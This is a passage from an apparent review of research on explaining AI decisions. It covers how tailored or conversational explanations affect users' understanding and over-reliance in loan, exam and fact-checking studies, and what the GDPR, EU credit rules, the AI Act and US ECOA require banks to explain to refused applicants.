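| 2025: trained model | 46% | 67% | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2025: original model | 46% | 54% | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 2025: reading alone | 45% | 47% | 4.1 | 4.1 |

People clearly learned from the conversations, including those with the trained model, though only five people talked to it about each type of explanation. But the conversations also gave them new information, while the readers had only the original material. Participants often asked basic questions, such as what a deep learning model is or what the colours in a heat map mean. A well-written introduction might have taught them as much. A fairer comparison would give the readers a transcript of someone else's conversation. If they learned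 less than the person who asked the questions, that would be evidence that fitting answers to the person helps.

Three people rated a sample of 30 of the trained model's answers and judged 13 to 20 percent to be factually wrong, depending on the type of question. Users' trust in the explanations still rose by nearly one point, about as much as after talking to an expert. The users were new to the subject, so they would have had trouble noticing the errors.

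### Do different people need different explanations?

None of these experiments tested tailoring directly by giving some people an explanation designed for them and others one designed for somebody else. Earlier work that adapted explanations to the listener has had mixed results. Mindlin and colleagues cite one study in which adaptive explanations did not consistently improve understanding, and another in which interactive explanations could improve it but took longer and left people less satisfied.

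Another approach is to give everyone the same explanations and see whether they affect people differently. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, did this with data from two earlier experiments, in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications with advice from an AI. They used a six-item questionnaire to divide participants by *need for cognition*, the tendency to seek out and enjoy mental effort.

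In Cau and Spano's study, some participants saw how much each input had contributed to the AI's advice, while others saw a more general account, such as a rule or a summary of how the model works. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, the list of contributions reduced over-reliance among people with low need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy thinking) and increased it among those with high need for cognition. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may use the details to convince themselves that the AI is right.

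This is weak evidence for such a striking pattern. It rests on 133 decisions, and the difference between the two groups is only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). The reduction among people with low need for cognition is not significant on its own (p = 0.10). The comparison is also between two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show whether either is better than no explanation.

A bank should not yet use this result to choose explanations for its loan officers. Cau and Spano split participants into high and low need for cognition at the middle of the scores, so one answer on the questionnaire could move an officer from one group to the other. Hiding the contributions from officers with high scores could also do harm, because when the AI was right, participants as a whole made more correct decisions with the contributions than with the general account.

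Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, studied 140 older adults in the United States (average age 66). Participants watched illustrated scenes in which a voice assistant called Robin reminds an older man to do something or warns him of a danger, and then explains why. Some explanations cite what he told Robin earlier, and others cite sensors in his home.

Explanations based on sensors got slightly higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and three other qualities, and the researchers found them especially beneficial in emergencies. The source of the information made the most difference when Robin spoke in a terse, reserved style, and it made no detectable difference to trust when Robin was enthusiastic and talkative.

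The study can help designers of assistants for older people, but it doesn't show that older people need different explanations from anyone else, because it had no younger participants. It also measured only opinions, since participants didn't have to use Robin or predict what it would do next.

### When pleasing becomes persuading

The explanations people like can be quite different from the ones that help them understand. In Mindlin and colleagues' experiment, the best and worst performers both rated the what-if question least useful, but the best performers asked it much more often. A designer relying on those ratings might have removed the question.

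Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between actual and self-rated understanding in 2023. Before the conversations, people who saw Grad-CAM heat maps picked the right classifier about 82 percent of the time. People who saw LIME explanations did so about 38 percent of the time, barely better than guessing among three classifiers. Both groups rated their understanding at just over 4 out of 7. A system that adjusts its explanations until users report that they understand may therefore stop too early for some people and continue too long for others.

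A system that adjusts to what people like can also persuade them. Mathur and colleagues had the assistant Robin give the same facts in a kind or a blunt style. When explaining a reminder to take out the rubbish, the kind version added that it "might be helpful", while the blunt version ended with an order to do it now. People who heard the kind version rated their trust in Robin and their willingness to rely on it higher, but not its intelligence. The comparison had no neutral version, so the bluntness may have lowered the ratings more than the kindness raised them. Either way, the wording affected how far people said they would rely on Robin without giving them any further reason to.

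Persuasion can be a legitimate aim. Wallis and Shortliffe note that a doctor may need convincing that surprising advice is right. Kass and Finin recommend building an argument on things the listener already believes. If the advice is good, this helps the listener see why. But a bank can use the same user model to find the argument that will make an applicant give up. An applicant who already feels guilty about money will readily accept a letter that dwells on the two missed payments, and may never check whether both were theirs.

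Every sentence in that letter could be true, but the bank would have chosen facts the applicant was likely to accept when it should have chosen facts they could use. As one safeguard, the bank could give every applicant the same core facts, including the inputs it counted and how to dispute them, and adapt only the rest.

An experiment that includes wrong decisions can show whether a friendlier letter informs people or merely wins them over, which ratings can't show. If the letter helps people understand, they should catch at least as many mistaken refusals as readers of a plain one. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* found that people relied too much on an AI's loan advice when they could discuss it in a chat, which is some reason for concern about friendlier letters.

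## How explanations change what users accept

People's opinions of an explanation reveal little about whether it helps them use an AI system well. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. When the chatbot gave an explanation but no sources, responses with right answers had an average rating of 5.52, and those with wrong answers 5.51.

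Ratings of trust have a different problem, because more trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. A bank wants its loan officers to believe the system's correct recommendations and doubt its mistaken ones, but a rating of an officer's overall trust can't show whether the officer does both.

### Two acceptance rates

Measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing how often people accept the system's correct outputs and how often they accept its incorrect ones. The second rate measures over-reliance. An explanation helps people judge outputs if it widens the gap between the two rates. If it raises both equally, it has only made people more willing to accept outputs, whether or not they are correct.

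Counting right decisions can hide this. Suppose the bank's chatbot recommends approving or refusing each of 100 applications, and is right about 70. A loan officer makes the final decisions, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 56 of 70 (80%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 15 of 30 (50%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
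| Right decisions | 71 | 75 |

With the explanations, the officer makes four more right decisions, despite missing more of the chatbot's mistakes. Accepting more of both the right and the wrong recommendations helps because most of the 100 are right. If only 50 were right, the same change in acceptance would leave the number of right decisions at 65. If only 30 were right, it would lower the number from 59 to 55.

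Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that in many experiments the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. When explanations improved decisions in such an experiment, participants may have understood the AI better or just deferred to it more often.

### Loan decisions with a dashboard or a chat

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* separates these possibilities for loan decisions. Its 306 participants, most with no background in machine learning, each judged whether ten applicants were creditworthy from 11 facts such as income, loan amount and credit history. For each applicant, they first decided on their own, then saw the AI's advice, which was right 70 percent of the time, and could change their decision.

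One of the five groups saw only the AI's advice. Another could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP attributions and counterfactuals. The other three groups got the same kinds of explanation in a chat. In the first chat version, people clicked buttons to choose questions. The second also compared the AI's reasons with the three facts that had mattered most to the person. In the third, people typed their own questions, and an agent built on GPT-4 chose the explanations and wrote the replies.

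With only two possible decisions, either the person or the AI must be right whenever they disagree. The researchers could therefore measure how often people changed a wrong judgement after correct advice, and how often they kept a correct judgement after wrong advice.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Switched to right advice | Kept a right judgement against wrong advice | Right decisions |
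|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chat with buttons | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chat that addresses the person's reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Chat with the GPT-4 agent | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four kinds of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a right judgement when the AI's advice was wrong. With the GPT-4 agent, they did so about nine times out of ten. People also corrected more of their own mistakes, although only the basic chat produced a significant improvement over advice alone. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and the number of right decisions did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). Every group did worse than someone who always followed the AI would have.

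The dashboard alone halved the rate at which people kept a right judgement, so conversation is not the main cause of the over-reliance. The GPT-4 chat was significantly worse than the dashboard, but the two chats with buttons were not. The GPT-4 comparison is more tentative because the researchers added that group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan. Each person also saw only about three wrong pieces of advice, so the rates are more informative about groups than about individuals.

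The paper's abstract says that people understood the AI better with a chat than with the dashboard, but the tests found no significant difference in how well people thought they understood it. The researchers also compared the three facts each person named as most important with the SHAP ranking. On this more objective measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations.

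Participants named the facts behind their own decisions, so someone who understood the AI's reasons and rightly rejected them would score badly on this measure. That flaw can't easily explain the result for the GPT-4 group, which almost always agreed with the AI. Its members seem to have accepted the AI's conclusions without adopting its reasons. They also spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, versus 22 for the group that saw only advice.

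The researchers suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand something better than they do. Consistent with this, people who reported more understanding and more trust also tended to over-rely more, though the correlation can't establish causation.

The content of the explanations may also have contributed. An attribution can pass every test of faithfulness to the model without showing whether the applicant will repay. If the model wrongly classifies someone as creditworthy because of a high income, the attribution will show high income as the reason, just as it would for someone who does repay. TalkToModel's users did better with a chat than with a dashboard, but they only had to find facts about a model, so an accurate description of it was enough.

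### Exam answers that people could not check

Palod and colleagues studied explanations that language models write for their own or each other's answers. They recruited 125 high school graduates and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not have solved the problems. DeepSeek R1 had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

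The five groups of 25 people saw either the answer alone or the answer with one of four additions: R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification of the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

The paper reports how often people accepted answers overall and how often they accepted right ones. Because half the answers were right, overall acceptance is the average of the two rates, so

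wrong answers accepted = 2 × overall acceptance − right answers accepted

For the reasoning trace, this gives 2 × 64.5 − 76.0 = 53.0 percent.

| What people saw | Accepted overall | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.9% | 53.7% | 7.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 76.0% | 53.0% | 23.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 64.6% | 52.4% | 12.2 |
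| One-sided justification | 66.0% | 75.0% | 57.0% | 18.0 |
| Arguments on both sides | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Another table in the paper directly reports how often users accepted wrong answers. Its figures differ by up to 1.4 points, but the order is the same.

The figures fit the paper's recommendation of two-sided arguments and its warning about one-sided justifications, since people accepted the fewest wrong answers with the former and the most with the latter. But the figures don't fit its claim that reasoning traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. People who saw a trace accepted 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. The figures also don't support the claim that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Traces did this at least as well, and the paper gives the same overall accuracy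 for both, 60.4 percent.

The introduction also says that traces and justifications significantly increased *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in the paper's figures, false trust was highest with no explanation (47.3 percent, compared with 41.9 for traces and 43.9 for justifications).

With 25 people per group, even the recommendation of two-sided arguments is uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the advantage of two-sided arguments over no explanation is about seven answers. Even if the judgements were all independent, the difference would have to be about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The main text reports no significance tests. The 15-point rise in accepting right answers with a trace is a little more convincing, but it could also shrink in a larger study.

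Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided justifications, the highest share of the four kinds of explanation, even though a different model had written them after R1 had answered. The trace, the only kind R1 produced while working toward its answer, had the lowest share at 56.5 percent. People accepted 87 percent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and judged 56 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

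### Links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues used factual questions that were easier to check, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half of participants answered each question correctly without help. In the main experiment, each participant answered eight questions with a chatbot's responses to consult. The responses varied in whether they were correct, whether they included an explanation and whether they included three links to sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot.

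| Response | When the chatbot was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with the bare answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers seemed plausible, so the absolute rates would not apply to ordinary questions.

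Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the paper reports no significant difference between the two. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, a statistically significant difference.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice based on several kinds of data, found a similar pattern. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate ones. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, so the improvement came from accepting more of the right advice. The paper warns against treating this improvement as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

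Kim and colleagues also found that people agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3 percent of those with a consistent one. For the question about Brazil, for example, the chatbot wrongly answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and these had arisen by accident, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference in agreement.

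### Longer and more confident explanations

An explanation can also make people more confident without giving them useful information. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right, based on its explanation. The questions came from academic tests and trivia quizzes.

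AUC measures how well estimates of whether an answer is correct separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities for their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

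In another experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest only stated how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which answers were correct. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest.

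The wording also had a strong effect, with "I am not sure" lowering people's estimates whatever the model's internal probability. So Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match that probability, to simulate a system that expresses doubt when its internal probability is low. In those cases, people's estimates were more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

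Yet this did not improve participants' own answers. The academic questions had four options, and most participants didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model would have been right 39 percent. A loan officer who doubts a recommendation has only one alternative, so good warnings might help more in that case. The models in this study are several generations old, and newer ones may write explanations that reveal more or less of their uncertainty.

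### Mazes and the cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is often a choice rather than a flaw in human thinking. People weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of catching a mistake. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, many will accept the answer without checking. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier.

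They tested this in five maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four exits, only one reachable from the start, and an AI suggested an exit. Its accuracy was usually 80 percent. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the line made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. In large mazes, which take a long time to solve, it reduced over-reliance. People could follow the line and check whether it crossed a wall instead of searching the whole maze.

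The form of the explanation also mattered. Other participants got the same path as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", and had to trace them on the maze themselves. These directions were no better than no explanation. By contrast, 15 people saw a line that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit.

Another experiment varied the benefit of checking by paying 1 cent or 50 cents per correctly solved maze. If the AI is wrong one time in five, catching every mistake is worth at most 0.2 cents per maze at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. People accepted fewer wrong exits when the reward was higher.

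These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but the mazes were an unusually favourable test because every wrong answer came with an error anyone could see, such as a path crossing a wall. An explanation of a wrong loan decision has no such obvious error.

### Why the results differ

In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, along with an AI's verdict on each and how certain it was. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. The evidence was easy to reach, since participants could open two documents about each claim on the same page. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

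Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest saw only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty.

| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| People who opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

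The groups did not differ significantly in their use of the verdicts, so explanations did not detectably increase over-reliance. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, such as the 4-point increase in the use of wrong verdicts among people who saw an explanation of the verdict. All three groups were also much better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones than the people who judged loans, exam answers or factual questions.

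Warren and colleagues attribute this to the evidence, but every participant had access to it, so the study had no comparison group without it. The available answers may also have helped. Opting for more research had no downside for participants and didn't require them to say that the AI was wrong, whereas participants in the loan study had to overrule it.

The cost of checking makes sense of much of the disagreement between these studies:

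| Task | What could expose a wrong answer | Effort needed | Effect of explanations on accepting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions | Nothing on the screen | Not possible | Large increase |
| Exam problems | An error in the reasoning | High | Little change, perhaps a decrease with two-sided arguments |
| Factual questions | A linked page or a contradiction | Moderate | Increase with explanations alone, decrease with sources |
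| Fact-checking | Documents on the same page | Low, even without an explanation | No detectable change |
| Large mazes | A line that crosses a wall | Low, but only with the explanation | Decrease |

This is an interpretation after the fact, and the studies differ in many other ways, including who took part and what they could earn. It also doesn't explain why people in the loan study relied on the AI far more when it gave explanations. If an explanation doesn't make checking easier, people should rely on the AI about as much as they would without the explanation, as they did with the written maze directions.

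One likely reason is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the answer is sound. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against the chatbot when it gave no explanation, and one complained that single-sentence answers "felt incomplete". The maze directions may not have had this effect because a string of lefts and rights doesn't sound knowledgeable the way a fluent paragraph about an applicant's finances does.

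### Arguments on both sides

If one-sided explanations persuade people, a system could also present the case against its own answer. The most direct evidence for this approach, from Palod and colleagues, is promising but weak, and the effect may depend on the reader. Among people who said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, those who saw two-sided arguments judged the AI correctly 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for those who saw only the answer. These groups were very small, but a well-written objection could plausibly lead someone to abandon a correct judgement.

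A language model can also write objections to a correct answer. For one integral that the AI had solved correctly, the case against the answer mostly listed possible mistakes, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step. A reader who couldn't solve the integral would not know whether the AI had made any of them.

For a loan, the chatbot might write that the applicant has missed two payments but has a steady income. This could remind a loan officer of a fact they had overlooked, but it would not show how much weight each fact deserves, which they need to know to spot a wrong recommendation.

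### Evidence next to the answer

Linking claims to evidence has better support, including from the experiment by Kim and colleagues. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) studied chatbots that make claims about data on sequences of events. Links from a claim to the analysis behind it made correct claims seem more accurate in one experiment and wrong claims seem less accurate in another. Both effects favor appropriate reliance, but they concern how accurate the claims seemed to people, not what people did with them.

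Source links can only help people catch a mistake if they open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but did not open them. More careful people may be more likely to click, which could explain part of the difference.

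Nearly everyone in the fact-checking study opened at least one document, probably in part because the documents were on the same page. A bank could similarly show the record of a missed payment beside the recommendation, so the officer doesn't have to look for it in another system.

Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how reliable the AI is. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw sources without an explanation answered 31.8 percent of questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong and 73.4 percent when it was right. With both, the figures were 23.1 and 79.9 percent. Adding the explanation therefore lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when the chatbot was wrong and raised it by 6.5 points when it was right, so sources alone give better average accuracy only if the chatbot is right less than about 57 percent of the time. That threshold applies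 only to these unusually hard questions, but the trade-off is general. If an AI is usually right, a persuasive explanation can improve the average decision while making the AI's remaining mistakes harder to catch.

Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy, though the sources in their own study were real and mostly accurate. Warren and colleagues hid where their documents came from, and some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

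### Judging before seeing the advice

A system can also make people think before they accept its advice, which is called *cognitive forcing*. It might ask for the person's own decision first, or make them wait before it shows an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced acceptance of wrong advice but also of right advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

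*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* shows that persuasive explanations can mislead people even after they have made their own decision. All 306 participants made a judgement before they saw the advice. When their judgement was right and the advice was wrong, those who used the GPT-4 chat still usually followed the advice. Deciding first may have helped somewhat, but the study had no group that skipped this step.

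An initial judgement is still useful for measuring reliance. If the bank has its officers record a decision before they see the chatbot's recommendation, it can count how often they change their minds. It could check whether they were right to change by testing them on old loans whose outcomes it already knows, including some where the chatbot's recommendation is wrong.

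## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

An applicant refused a loan can't overrule the chatbot's recommendation as a loan officer can, but the law in the European Union and the United States entitles them to an explanation. The relevant laws are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Consumer Credit Directive and AI Act, and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whose detailed rules are in Regulation B.

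| Law | Decisions it covers | When the bank must explain | What it must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Decisions made solely by software, with legal or similarly significant effects | On request, normally within a month | The logic involved and the consequences for the person |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumer loans where software helped to assess the borrower | On request | The assessment of whether the borrower can repay |
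| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | On request | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Any refusal of credit, by software or by people | Within 30 days of a complete application, or on request | The specific main reasons |

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian woman, known in court documents as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it didn't have to say more because of a trade secret.

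The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had already explained enough, although the agency had told CK nothing further.

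CK sued again. The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose, and the expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value that each factor received for CK, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert said the agency should also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

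Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by software, unless a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to these automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of an individual decision only in its preamble, but the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) provides one, because people can't contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

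According to the judgment, the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. It must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the software used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A company is not excused from explaining a decision because its system is complicated.

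The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. An explanation that a language model writes after the decision, however fluent, would meet this requirement only if it matched what the scoring software did. The agency's statement about equal weighting sounded like an explanation but didn't account for the refusal, and the court held that the agency had to explain how it had arrived at the real result.

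The court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed such counterfactual explanations for these decisions eight years earlier. The court did not require this form of explanation, nor did it adopt the expert's list.

An applicant can check the facts behind a decision by using another part of Article 15, which entitles people to see the personal data a company holds about them.

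### Who decides what is a trade secret

A company may have a good reason to keep its formula from competitors, and the calculation may involve other people's data. Under the judgment, a company that objects to disclosure on these grounds must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case.

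For the bank, this could mean showing its weights to the authority but giving the applicant only the facts used and a counterfactual. The authority could then rerun the formula to check the counterfactual, which the applicant cannot do.

### When a loan officer makes the final decision

The GDPR's right to an explanation depends on software having made the decision alone. If a loan officer reads a credit score, considers the rest of the file and then refuses the loan, the bank can argue that the right doesn't apply. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, describes a 2023 judgment, concerning the German credit agency SCHUFA, that limits this argument. The court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract.

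The EU's revised rules on consumer loans go further, because they apply whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, the borrower can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, state their own view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The text reprinted by LawPlayer, a legal website, requires the explanation to cover the logic and risks of the processing. Under *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), these rules apply from 20 November 2026. A directive works through national laws, so the borrower's exact rights depend on the country.

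Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions made partly by people. It requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, a European Commission website. The duty falls on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, so the bank must explain its decision even if it bought its model from another company. A person is entitled to an explanation only if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

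It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted that summer, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change or postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify AI systems as high-risk. For the group that includes credit assessment, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). An applicant could argue that the right already exists because the Act lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses. The bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amendment doesn't resolve this question.

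Many existing high-risk systems may remain exempt for longer. If a system is already in use when the classification rules take effect, the Act generally applies only after a significant change to its design. A private bank that introduced its model before December 2027 and never significantly changed the design might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an argument that this may limit the article's practical effect. A refused borrower will probably get more from the GDPR and the new credit rules than from Article 86. It could matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after looking at an AI system's ranking, because hiring has no equivalent of the credit rules.

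### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before most of them used complicated models. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Collazo, 2021) quotes a statement that the law has two purposes, which are to discourage lenders from discriminating by making them explain refusals, and to help applicants learn where they fall short.

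A lender can either send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). The reasons must be specific, so it isn't enough to write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or that the refusal followed the lender's internal policy. But America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes official commentary that lets lenders leave out how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had lived at their address for too short a time.

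The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, applied them to algorithms in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is so complex that the reasons are hard to identify. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on the official sample form if it did not accurately describe why they had refused the applicant.

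The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, among 67 documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, a summary by the National Consumer Law Center, notes that the bureau did not question the content of any of them. Lenders have lost an official reading of the rules, but the rules still require specific reasons and make no exception for complicated models.

The second circular's warning would matter for this bank. A clerk might well tick the sample form's reason "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" for an applicant who earns 40,000, but the bank's formula ignores the amount requested. The applicant might then ask for a smaller loan, and the formula would give them the same 30 points.

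### One refusal, three notices

No regulator or court has approved the notices below, but each contains what the relevant law appears to require. The American one can be very short:

> We are unable to approve your loan application. The principal reasons are your missed payments, your income, and your debt payments in relation to your income.

The bank would also have to add a standard paragraph stating that federal law prohibits discrimination in lending. If the missed payments came from a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bank to name the bureau and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes.

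Under the GDPR, the bank would have to write more:

> Our software refused your application automatically. It used three facts about you: your income of 40,000 a year, two missed payments, and yearly debt payments equal to 35 percent of your income. A higher income raises your score, and missed payments and debts lower it. You scored 30 and needed 50. You would have passed with no missed payments and debt payments equal to 25 percent of your income, or with an income of 60,000 and debt payments of 6,000 a year. You can tell us your side, contest the result and ask an employee to review the decision.

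With small changes, the same text should serve under the Consumer Credit Directive. A notice under Article 86 would concentrate on what the software did and what was left to people:

> Our software calculates a score from an applicant's income, missed payments and debts. We refuse every application that scores below 50. Yours scored 30, and no employee reviewed it. Compared with our average applicant, you lost the most points for your two missed payments, followed by your income and your debts.

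The notices would differ more if a loan officer had made the final decision. The American notice could stay the same as long as the officer relied on the same reasons. The Article 86 notice would have to describe what the officer could see and whether they were free to overrule the score.

### What the list of reasons leaves out

Suppose another applicant earns 48,000, has missed one payment and has a debt ratio of 26 percent. The formula gives this person 40 + 24 − 8 − 10.4 = 45.6, so the bank refuses them too. Compared with the average applicant, they lost the most points for the missed payment, then for income, then for debt. Under American law, the bank could therefore send both people the same three reasons in the same order.

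Without the missed payment, the second applicant would score 53.6 and get the loan, so they may only need to wait until it no longer counts. The first applicant would be refused even with no missed payments. Unlike the list of reasons, a counterfactual would show each applicant how far they are from passing.

The list also omits the number of missed payments, so an applicant can't use it to spot a miscount. The shortest lawful notice therefore does little for the educational purpose Collazo describes, although American lenders may include more.

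### Too many counterfactuals, and some impossible ones

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that both kinds of explanation highlight a few facts and withhold the rest, which gives whoever chooses the facts a good deal of power. Countless combinations of inputs would have passed the bank's formula. A bank that wanted to discourage the applicant from reapplying could mention only that they would have needed an income of 80,000 at the same debt ratio, which is true but leaves out easier routes to approval. None of the laws specifies how many counterfactuals a bank must give or how it should choose them.

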